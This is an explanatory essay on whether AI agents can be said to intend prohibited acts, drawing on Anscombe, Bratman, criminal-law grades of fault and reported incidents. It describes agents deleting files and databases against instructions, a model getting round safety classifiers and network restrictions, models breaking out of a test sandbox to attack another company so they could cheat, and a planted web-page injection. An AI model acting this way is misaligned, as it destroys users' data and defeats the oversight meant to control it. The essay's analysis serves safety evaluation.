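# Attributing intent to AI agents when judging whether their policies are safe

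## What it means to say that an agent intends something

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools for doing these things. When an agent does something its instructions forbid, the people deciding whether to keep using it tend to ask whether it meant to. Attributing intent to an AI agent is the attempt to answer that question, and it draws on the philosophy of action, criminal law and recent experiments with language models. The answer matters for safety because an agent that did damage on purpose will probably behave differently next time from one that did it by mistake.

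TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026 that makes the question more concrete. A software developer asked a coding agent to make 11 repairs to programs that analyse historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 "junctions", which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk. These pointed to the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the old environment, it followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were originals. The agent then told the developer that it had broken something.

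This looks like an accident and probably was (the account rests on the developer's own Reddit post, since deleted). But nearly all the evidence that it was an accident comes from the detail about the junctions. In a smaller, invented case without any such detail, an agent is told to make a program's tests pass and not to touch the settings file. The log contains those instructions, a command that deletes the settings file, a successful test, and a message that the job is done.

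Several explanations fit this log equally well. The settings file may have been making the tests fail, and the agent deleted it so that they would pass. The agent may have wanted to clear the folder containing the file, known that the file would be deleted too, and gone ahead. It may have suspected that the file was in the folder and not looked. Or it may have got the path wrong. Each explanation suggests a different fix and a different prediction about what the agent will later do in other people's folders.

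### Agent, policy and run

An agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps each situation the agent meets to an action. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, writes it as a function Π: H̄ → A, where H̄ is the set of histories the agent can observe and A is the set of actions open to it. Nobody can write out this function for a language-model agent. It comes from the model's weights, instructions and tools, and it usually involves chance, so the same situation can lead to different actions. A run is one episode of an agent working on a task, from first input to last action. Prohibited conduct means actions or outcomes that a law, a developer's rule or the limits of a task forbid.

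A run shows how a policy acts only in the situations that came up during that run. Judging the policy safe means making a claim about how it would act in all the others.

Ashton gives a toy example in which two drones with different policies make the same run. A delivery drone must cross a city, laid out as a three-by-three grid, from the bottom left to the top right by the shortest route it can find, and the central square is a no-fly zone. One drone's policy is to fly diagonally over the centre. Its value function, a table of the expected cost of the rest of the trip from each square, puts the whole trip at 2.8, the length of two diagonals. Another drone's policy is to go round the edge, at an expected cost of 3.4, but a gust of wind pushes it over the centre. An observer on the ground would see the same track both times. Ashton concludes that the diagonal drone directly intended to enter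 the forbidden square and that the windblown one did not, because it neither steered there nor expected to go there.

Ashton can reach this verdict because the drone's whole policy fits in a one-page table. Nobody has such a table for a language model, and most methods for testing intent are attempts to make up for not having one.

### Three uses of the word

Modern discussion of intention starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes three uses of the word. The first is intention for the future, as in "I am going to clear that folder tonight". The second is intentional action, as when someone deletes a file intentionally rather than by mistake. The third is the intention with which someone acts, as when she deletes the file to get the tests to pass.

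For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, but only under a particular description of the action, since a person may know what they are doing under one description and not under another. In the September case, it makes sense to ask why the agent was clearing an old test environment. The agent was also deleting the developer's originals, but the question does not seem to apply under that description. "Did the agent intend it?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which description of the action "it" refers to. Similarly, the diagonal drone aims at the central square, but if nothing in its policy represents the no-fly rule, it does not aim at breaking the rule.

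Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm, which works the pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If poisoning them is his purpose, each description gives the intention behind the one before it. An agent's run can be described in the same way. It issues a command, which deletes a file, which lets the tests pass, which completes the task. Much of the argument about an agent's motive is about whether the prohibited act was a step towards its goal or only a side effect.

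Anscombe then supposes that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. On her account, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, though she immediately asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that a man who keeps pumping after learning of the poison intentionally poisons the household, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. Philosophers also dispute which of the three uses is basic. Since Donald Davidson's later work, most have explained the other two through intention as a mental state, but followers of Anscombe resist this.

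A safety evaluator can leave that dispute open but does need to know which use a given claim involves. Knowing whether an action was intentional helps separate accidents from other actions, but forecasting what the agent will do depends mostly on the intention with which it acted, because that intention indicates where else the act would serve the same purpose. An agent that deleted the settings file to get a passing test is a risk wherever a protected file stands between it and a passing test. Intention for the future matters mainly when something stops a run before the agent has done what it had settled on. Whether such an intention amounts to commitment to a plan is a separate topic.

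The evaluator's forecast is easy to confuse with an intention. "I am going to fail this exam" can be a prediction or the announcement of a plan. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that we justify a prediction with evidence and an expression of intention with reasons for acting. "This agent will delete protected files again" is a prediction, and a claim about the agent's intent is at most one piece of the evidence for it.

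### The grades of fault

Criminal law has sorted such cases for centuries, and its categories are finer than "on purpose" and "by accident". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys these categories in English and American law to find definitions that could apply to software. The American wording comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have adapted.

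An actor has **direct intent** when it acts to bring about an outcome, either as an end or as a means. The Code's term for such an outcome is the actor's "conscious object". In the file case, the agent deletes the settings file because the tests fail while it exists, so it intends the deletion as a means, even if it does not want the file gone for its own sake. Similarly, an English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official, since the bribe was his means. The actor can also intend an outcome that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits, intended to shoot his victim. An agent with direct intent is the most worrying kind to redeploy, because if one route to the deletion is closed, it has a reason to look for another.

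An actor has **oblique intent** when he does not seek an outcome but is almost certain that his act will cause it. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die but not wishing to kill them. English juries may infer intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty" and the defendant appreciated this. The agent that clears a folder, knowing that the settings file is inside, has this grade of intent. Unlike the agent with direct intent, it would presumably spare the file if doing so had no downside.

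Ashton expects side effects of this kind to be the more common problem in algorithms, and the easier one for a court, which does not have to establish the algorithm's ultimate aim. The hard part is the knowledge condition. An agent cannot foresee a forbidden outcome that its model of the world leaves out, so a test based on what the agent foresaw will always clear it. A developer could even benefit from building agents that foresee little. Ashton's 2020 paper concludes that courts must either judge algorithms by an external standard or accept that some designs will never intend to break any law.

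Under the Code, a reckless actor "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". An agent that thinks the file may be in the folder and deletes the folder without looking is reckless in this sense. A possible real case occurred on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying (Tom's Guide, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*).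 If that account is accurate, the agent was reckless. But the agent gave it after the event and under reproach, and a model can write a plausible confession whether or not it is true.

How much risk is unjustifiable depends on the stakes. Ashton compares a 0.5% chance of breaking a window with a 0.5% chance of killing someone. It also depends on how often the risk is taken, which matters more for software than for people. At 0.5% per run, the chance of at least one bad outcome in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. A risk that would be tolerable for one employee to take once therefore becomes a near certainty of harm when a company runs the same policy all day.

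**Negligence.** A negligent actor is unaware of a risk but should have been aware of it by some standard. For example, an agent gets a path wrong when a careful agent would have checked it. The September deletion fits this category best, as does an August 2026 case in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The agent was testing a guard against dangerous deletions. The guard worked, but the clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory the guard had just protected. Ashton leaves open whether the standard should be that of a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. Mishaps that no amount of care would have prevented, such as the gust of wind, are not negligent, though some offences require only proof of harm, regardless of the actor's state of mind.

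All but the last of these grades depend on what the actor was aware of, and an explicit prohibition does not settle that. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, against explicit instructions. The instructions show that the agent had received the rule, but not that the rule played any part in its choice of command. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects real incidents from public sources, notes that an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing another objective, or may have misunderstood or failed to recall its instructions. The study's classifier is instructed to assume ordinary error when in doubt. This is a sensible default for counting incidents, but it leads to an undercount, and the study predicts that ordinary error will become a less plausible explanation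 as models improve.

Developers' own accounts can place one model in two grades. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which in a handful of cases wiped users' home directories while trying to set up a temporary one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's explanation that the model "makes an honest mistake". Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already reported that the model tended to go beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, though at low absolute rates. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds, citing the system card, that the model may assume actions are permitted unless explicitly prohibited. The two accounts are compatible because "honest mistake" describes one command in one run, while the tendency belongs to the policy. A policy that assumes permission unless told otherwise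 will make more honest mistakes than one that asks.

Researchers who grade agents' behaviour already use distinctions like these, usually without the legal names, but they draw the line in different places. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test in which a model can enter an override code that stops an emergency rescue. The grader must count the run as harmful if the model used the code knowing what it does, and as harmless if the model thought the code would send help. This sets the threshold at knowledge. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer. Its graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to decide whether the harm was an "intended goal" or a mistake made while pursuing a harmless goal. An agent that foresaw the harm and did not care fits neither category. The two studies' rates of intentional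 harm would therefore not be comparable even if both graders worked perfectly.

### Whose intent

At least four parties can have intentions about the same run. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product and sets its standing instructions, and the user gives it the task. The fourth is the agent itself, if it has intentions at all. In the PocketOS case, the developer was Anthropic, the deployer was the company behind Cursor, and the user was PocketOS. No report suggests that any of them wanted the database deleted.

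*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls harm unintentional when the agent's operator did not seek it, whatever the agent was doing. In one of its examples, an agent told to reduce the number of customers who cancel discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. The harm counts as unintentional because the operator never intended it. For the agent, however, the messages are a means to its goal, which would be direct intent on the legal grades. Another example adds a fifth party, an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page. A browsing agent reads the instruction and starts to send out private data. The attacker has the harmful purpose but is a stranger to everyone who set the agent running.

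An agent can also act on an intent that its user doesn't share. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, where the model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where the model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. Refusing harmful requests would prevent harmful compliance but do little to prevent agentic misalignment.

An agent can intentionally break a rule to serve someone else's respectable aim, as the man who bribed the mayor did. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model had tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. It added that these attempts "were aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". This is a claim about the intention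 with which the model acted. If it is correct, the attempts should become rarer when tasks no longer run into barriers. But it doesn't lower the grade of fault, because the model chose the means to the user's end, and a means is directly intended.

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say software intends anything, which many philosophers and lawyers would dispute. One open question is whether intent can be ascribed to software at all, and in what sense. Another is how anyone could test such an ascription when the log is consistent with several explanations and the agent's own explanation may be invented. A third is whether knowing an agent's intent helps people predict prohibited conduct better than counting the agent's past violations does.

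## Whether software can have intentions

In computing, calling a program an "agent" does not imply that it has a mind or intentions. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports from a symposium on philosophy and AI that AI researchers often use the word without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually mean something more demanding. Anyone who claims that a coding agent intended to delete a settings file therefore needs a reason to think software can have intentions at all. Philosophers have offered three very different reasons.

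### An inner state, a best interpretation or a useful label

The most demanding basis for attributing an intention is an inner state. Representationalists, who follow the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing the system's behaviour. By a similar standard, the coding agent would have intended the deletion only if some pattern of activity in its network represented the deletion and helped cause the command.

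A log can't show whether software has intentions, so an investigator has to look inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how this would work. The investigator writes down the roles that beliefs, desires and intentions play, finds a candidate state, and classifies it if it plays exactly one of those roles. The paper argues that the tools for this run into trouble even in paradigm cases and that they also need evidence from behaviour. The Decoder reports that the philosopher David Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability. It aims to tell from a model's internals that, for example, the model wants to win.

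Interpretationists require much less. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever its internal workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this requires neither intelligence nor consciousness, only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole.

A player who takes what Daniel Dennett called the **intentional stance** can predict a chess program's moves by ignoring its code, supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen, and working out what a sensible player with that aim would do. An *intention* is naturally understood here as the plan that connects the aim to the move. Dennett claimed that anything this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

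Beliefs and desires explain actions together, so one action is never enough to identify either. An agent might delete the settings file because it wants the tests to pass and believes the file is blocking them, or because it wants a tidy folder and believes the file is junk. Donald Davidson, another leading interpretationist, proposed choosing between such explanations by the principle of charity, which is roughly to prefer the one that makes the subject mostly right about the world and mostly consistent.

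Interpreting a single run charitably can make a mistake look intentional. If we assume the agent was right about where the file was, then it knew what it was deleting. The remedy is to interpret more behaviour. Suppose the agent leaves protected files alone in fifty other runs, and deletes one only when two folders have nearly the same name. A mistake about the path is then the better interpretation of its behaviour as a whole. According to *AI Wellbeing*, interpretationists agree with dispositionalists, who hold a closely related view, that what counts is how a system is disposed to act across situations. For an AI agent, that means its policy, so neither an interpretationist nor a safety evaluator can get what they need from one log.

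The least demanding justification for saying that software "intends" something is that the word is a useful label. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read Dennett this way, as offering a strategy for prediction that implies nothing about what the system really is. Dennett's line about believers suggests that he meant more. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives everyday examples, such as a phone that "thinks" it is in the car park and a mail server that "won't talk" to the network. He regards these as harmless insofar as everyone understands them as shorthand, because then nobody takes them seriously enough to tell the mail server to try harder. He doesn't claim that a system built on a language model could never deserve words like "believes" or "intends".

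People already treat coding agents in ways that nobody treats a mail server. After the PocketOS deletion, someone asked the agent to explain its actions and got something close to a confession. Telling a coding agent to try harder can also change what it does, because the rebuke becomes part of the text that the model works from. Talking about software as if it had intentions is therefore more useful with agents than with phones, but also easier to take literally.

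### The case for ascribing intentions to language-model agents

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, assess language models against existing theories of mind and find strong evidence for inner representations. One of their main examples is a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model did equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. Freire and colleagues, who are sceptical about machine intentions, add that interfering with the internal board changed the model's behaviour, so the board plays the causal role that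 representationalists require.

However, an internal board is more like a belief than an intention. It is evidence that the model keeps track of the game, but little evidence about whether anything inside the model stands for a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention work suggesting that the model picks its moves with thousands of one-off rules, which would make it look less like a mind pursuing an aim. They conclude that language models have robust representations, but that it remains open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require.

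Coding agents provide the best evidence of such dispositions. They break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change course when a plan fails. Often they write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretationist would naturally describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention, which is its current plan. Earlier evidence was thinner, such as a finding that ChatGPT-3 made more generous offers in a bargaining game after playing the side that receives them.

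Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion by studying language. On the view they call bibliotechnism, a language model is like a photocopier or a printing press, and its text means something only because the human originals did. But models can also coin a name for something that nobody had named, and that name can't inherit its reference from a human original. Its reference can be explained if the model has beliefs and intentions of its own, and an interpretationist can accept that it does.

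In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning are not. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards over a series of steps, so it becomes sensitive to how one output affects what it can do next. In supervised learning, it only learns to match inputs to the right outputs. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université give his criterion as the capacity to produce outputs that can be explained by the system's "sensitivity to instrumental value". This excludes image classifiers and any system whose useful behaviour comes entirely from its designer's knowledge. A model that had only learned to predict text would have trouble meeting the criterion, but developers now also train agents with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, which seems to be the kind of training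 his account calls for.

Agency may also come in degrees. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) profiles each system along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) has a similar list of seven capacities and classes a robot vacuum cleaner as a low-grade agent. The vacuum's path across the floor might look like that of a speck of dust in a draught, but its movements are organised around a task. A drone that steers over a no-fly zone differs in the same way from one that a gust blows there. On these accounts, it is more useful to ask which capacities a particular claim about intent relies on than to ask whether the system is an agent. For example, the claim that an agent deleted a file as a means to passing a test requires goal-directedness and some grasp of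 means, but not long-term planning.

One common objection to attributing intentions to software is that its goals aren't its own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Goldstein and Levinstein also count externally set goals as a complication for interpretationists. Where an agent's goals come from might matter for its moral status, but I think it matters much less for safety.

 

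An employee who takes on a task from a manager still intends to do it, and the same can be true of an AI agent. More importantly, the agent chooses the means, which usually include the prohibited act. Chai and Railton likewise note that people mostly set the end goals of current systems, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans.

### Imitation

A more basic objection is that language models only imitate. Developers first train them to predict the next word of human text, so a model that writes "I'll delete the file to fix the tests" may just be producing what a programmer would plausibly write. Critics call such models "stochastic parrots". In a related thought experiment, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to impersonate one of the people on it. The impersonation fails when a good answer depends on things on the islands that the octopus can't observe.

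Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a good way to predict text about it, just as some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict a physics textbook. They add that human learning also involves a lot of pattern recognition, and nobody concludes from this that humans understand nothing. Freire and colleagues think this misses the point of the parrot metaphor. They take the metaphor to mean that, whatever internal structure models have, their training doesn't give them the grounded, social relation to meaning that people have.

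Coding agents are in a better position than the octopus, since they can list a folder's contents, run a command and read the error message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Even if they are right, those intentions are about words, and a system could mean nothing by "delete" and still delete files in order to make tests pass.

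The objection survives only as a rival explanation of particular acts. The agent may have deleted the settings file out of habit, because programmers in its training data often delete such files at that point, and not because of the effect on the tests. Unlike a purpose, a habit should persist in cases where the deletion no longer helps, so experiments can distinguish the two.

### Goals that change with the prompt

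Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not "normal agents", because nothing in them is stable enough to own a goal. They list four features of the underlying models:

- The model is stateless. It keeps no record from one call to the next.
- It is stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.
- It is sensitive to wording, and small changes in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour.
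- Everything it learns about its surroundings reaches it as text.

They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same thing within and across sessions, and be reasonably consistent. These four features undermine all of these requirements. In their view, adding memory doesn't help much, because it only puts more text into the prompt. Tools don't help much either, because the same unstable process controls how they are used.

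Within a single run, the objection is weaker than it looks because the software around the model normally feeds the record of the run back in at each step, so a plan written at step 3 can still guide step 30. The record can get cut or garbled, as Perrier and Bennett point out, but people also forget plans.

Instability is a bigger problem across runs, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals. Alternatively, a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour, and the inconsistencies may show that what the model says differs from what it believes.

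Both replies create a problem for a safety evaluator. If every session is a new agent, a bad intention found in one session is little evidence about the next, and the evaluator has to ask how often the policy produces agents with that intention. If there is one hidden goal, the evaluator has to derive predictions from it that could fail, because "it wants to please the user" can be stretched to fit almost anything. Perrier and Bennett accept that the importance of the instability is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure the instability before, during and after deployment.

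### Playing a character

Shanahan and other researchers have also proposed treating a model's dialogue as role-play. On this view, a model that writes "I was desperate to finish" is producing the words of a character, and no one behind the character needs to be desperate. Freire and colleagues favour this description because it captures the human-like performance without attributing human properties to the model.

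Role-play explains an AI agent's words better than its actions. If an agent deletes a database while playing a character, the database is still gone, and the character's goals may be the best available guide to what happens next. An evaluator can then attribute the intention to the character and treat the policy as what determines which characters appear and when.

Evidence about a model's intentions can be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the intentional stance as a practical tool, but warns that it can be much harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. A test scenario written like a thriller may therefore elicit harmful behavior that would never appear in ordinary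 office work. A model may also behave better than usual if the scenario is recognizably a test.

### The dispute over "rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account in The Korea Times, the models got onto the internet without human direction, looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. OpenAI described them as going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The company had reduced their guardrails because it believed the environment was isolated.

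Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing the hack as an AI acting on its own was needless anthropomorphism and drew blame away from OpenAI. He said that switching off safeguards is "a human decision" and that the system had followed its prompt, so it had not gone rogue in that sense. OpenAI's instructions had called for "complex attack paths". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, disagreed about whether the system had acted on its own. He said that, as far as anyone could tell, it "did this hack all by itself", including the apparent decision to target Hugging Face.

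These positions are mostly compatible. People chose to lower the guardrails and ask for attacks, but according to OpenAI, no person chose the target. The word "rogue" combines two claims, that nobody directed the attack and that the models had an aim of their own. OpenAI's account supports the first but counts against the second, since the goal it describes is the test that OpenAI set. It would be more accurate to say that the models pursued an assigned goal by means nobody had authorised.

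Cools is right that such language can shift blame, but it doesn't have to, because holding the model responsible need not make the company less so. A company that says its model chose to break into another firm has also admitted to building that model and running it with weaker safeguards. Shea-Blymyer's account does illustrate Shanahan's worry, however. It describes the agent as having "sort of thought to itself" about who would have the answers, and then going to "the teacher's house" to steal them. The account is vivid and gives the agent a specific motive, though OpenAI was still investigating at the time.

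### Tests that need only the label

If the sceptics are right that "intends" is only a label for a pattern in behaviour, experiments that change an agent's situation and observe what it does would still be almost as useful. If the agent deletes the settings file when the file blocks the software tests, and leaves it alone otherwise, that result holds whatever we call the behaviour. The same is true of scores that compare the agent's policy with other policies it could have followed, replays of a run with one detail edited, and searches for a condition that triggers the forbidden act. Imputation, the legal practice of treating an actor as having an intent, has never required a finding about inner states.

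The label view weakens the agent's own statements most as evidence. If an inner state caused the deletion, the agent might report that state in its chain of thought. On the label view there may be no such state to report, so an evaluator can rely on the text only to the extent that similar text has predicted behaviour before. The view also weakens claims that an agent was committed to a plan it never carried out, unless they amount to predictions that it would have carried on.

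Some legal grades of fault are easier to apply to AI agents than others. Direct intent can be tested through behaviour, because an agent that acts for an outcome should stop when the act no longer leads to it. Oblique intent and recklessness depend on what the agent was aware of, which can't always be inferred from its behaviour. An agent that knows the settings file is in the folder and doesn't care will issue the same command as one that doesn't know. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs to look inside the model or find other behaviour that depends on the knowledge, such as a correct answer to a question about what the folder contains.

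The label also supports weaker forecasts. It summarises the agent's conduct in tested situations and gives little reason to expect the same conduct in very different ones. An inner state that represented the goal and drove the action would give such a reason, since the agent would carry it into new situations. An evaluator who has only the label therefore has to test more widely.

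## Intention as commitment to a plan

Suppose someone halts the coding agent after it has written that it will delete the settings file next, but before it runs the command. There is no action to interpret, so we can only ask whether the agent had settled on deleting the file, which is a question about intention for the future. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the account of such intentions that computer scientists later built into software.

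### What an intention does

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some things in advance. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

His example is a trip home. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This settles whether he is going, but he still has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out before comparing any options. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining two, a cab and a bus.

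An intention to fly settles a choice, prompts a search for means and, together with the person's other plans, rules out conflicting options. It also resists reconsideration, which Bratman calls a defining feature of intention. Planning would be of little use to someone who reconsidered every plan each morning.

A desire, unlike an intention, does not commit an agent to a plan. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote a later passage in which he calls a desire "merely a potential influencer" of what he will do. An AI agent that writes out reasons for deleting a file may have shown only that it has something like a desire to delete it.

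A person committed to a plan resists reconsidering it, but sometimes has to. Suppose Bratman has decided to go to the theatre. He has to reconsider if he comes to believe that he can't go, but not if he learns of another reason to go. Other cases fall in between, such as finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. Habit usually determines whether he reconsiders in these cases, because deliberating every time would use up the time that planning saves. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection.

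Commitment to a plan matters for safety because an agent halfway through a task might ignore a warning it would have heeded at the start. An evaluator who shows the warning only at the start would miss this.

Bratman also argues that people can do something intentionally without having settled on doing it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows this. Since both shots are difficult, it makes sense to try for both. If he hits the first target through skill, he has hit it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit each target, in the sense of planning to, because he knew the two plans couldn't both succeed.

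An AI agent can try several ways around a barrier while expecting most of them to fail. In the legal sense, it directly intends whatever it achieves this way, even though it was never committed to any one route. An evaluator should therefore test for commitment to the outcome rather than to a particular command.

### Goals that last until they are met

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned much of this into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if three conditions hold:

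- CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*): *x* has chosen a future in which *p* becomes true.
- BEL(*x*, ¬*p*): *x* believes that *p* is not yet true.
- *x* will not give up this choice before it comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it right after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. As far as anyone can tell, the agent in the September case did not believe that it was about to delete originals.

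The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that the definition has some odd consequences. For example, under the theory's other assumptions, a goal that an agent holds for long enough can come true without the agent doing anything about it. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) try to repair these consequences, and they fix this one by assuming that agents don't put things off forever.

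Another problem is that, on this account, nobody can intend to do the same thing twice in a row, because after the first time they no longer believe it still needs doing. Tying each action to an expected outcome fixes this. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. Similarly, when an AI agent runs a deletion command again after an error, the repetition alone doesn't show commitment. The evaluator has to ask what the second attempt was supposed to achieve that the first did not.

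The lecture slides *Intentionality* add a third way for an intention to end, by becoming superfluous once the agent achieves the larger intention it served. This matters for instrumental goals, since an agent that wants the settings file gone only so that the tests will pass should lose interest in the file once they pass.

Cohen and Levesque's definition is stricter than Bratman's account. A theatregoer who changes his mind when he sees the ticket price had an ordinary intention, but he never had a persistent goal, because he gave up without believing that he had seen the play or that he never could. An evaluator who applied the strict definition would clear every agent that gives up when an act becomes too difficult, including some that would go through with it if it were easy.

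### Programs that store their intentions

Agents that keep their intentions in a list are the easiest to judge. Engineers have built such agents, called belief-desire-intention programs, since the 1980s. According to Rao and Georgeff (1995), beliefs represent the program's information, desires its motivation and intentions the results of its deliberation, and together these determine how the system behaves. An early example is the mobile robot in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) by Georgeff and Lansky. The robot can reason about its beliefs, desires and intentions and change them because they are explicit items in its memory.

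An evaluator can find out what such a robot intends by reading the entry. The halted run from the start of this section would not be puzzling, because "delete the settings file" either is or isn't among the current intentions. Anscombe's problem of descriptions remains, however. If the entry is "clear folder B" and the settings file is in folder B, the evaluator also has to check whether the program's beliefs include that fact.

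An agent built on a language model has no entry that commits it to a plan. The to-do lists that coding agents write look like one, but the model may follow its list, ignore it or rewrite it. The list is evidence of what the agent will do, and it is stronger evidence the more often the agent sticks to its lists.

Ferreira (2026) argues more generally, in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, that a language model can reason fluently without maintaining durable commitments. This theoretical paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

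*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes training probes to read three properties from a model's internal activity. One is goal persistence, which the paper describes as pursuing a goal despite obstacles by changing strategy when an approach fails. Boddy and Joseph would also use the probes to increase or decrease this property, but they haven't tested the proposal. Even if it worked, the goal persistence probe would measure how persistent an agent is without showing a developer which goal or plan the agent is committed to.

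### Reinforcement learners that do not plan

Some learned agents don't write a plan. A model-free reinforcement learner has no model of the world for predicting what its actions will do. After training, choosing an action is like looking it up in a table.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin argue that such agents can have intentions even though they do not plan ahead. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to slow deliberation. They start from the legal theorist R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want the outcome, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The agent's reward can stand in for wanting. It is harder to identify a belief, but training made the action more likely because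 it tended to lead to the outcome, so the connection between action and outcome is built into the policy.

Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the agent can't predict anything. They turn instead to another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Many reinforcement learners have a value function, and a sudden drop in its estimate looks something like disappointment.

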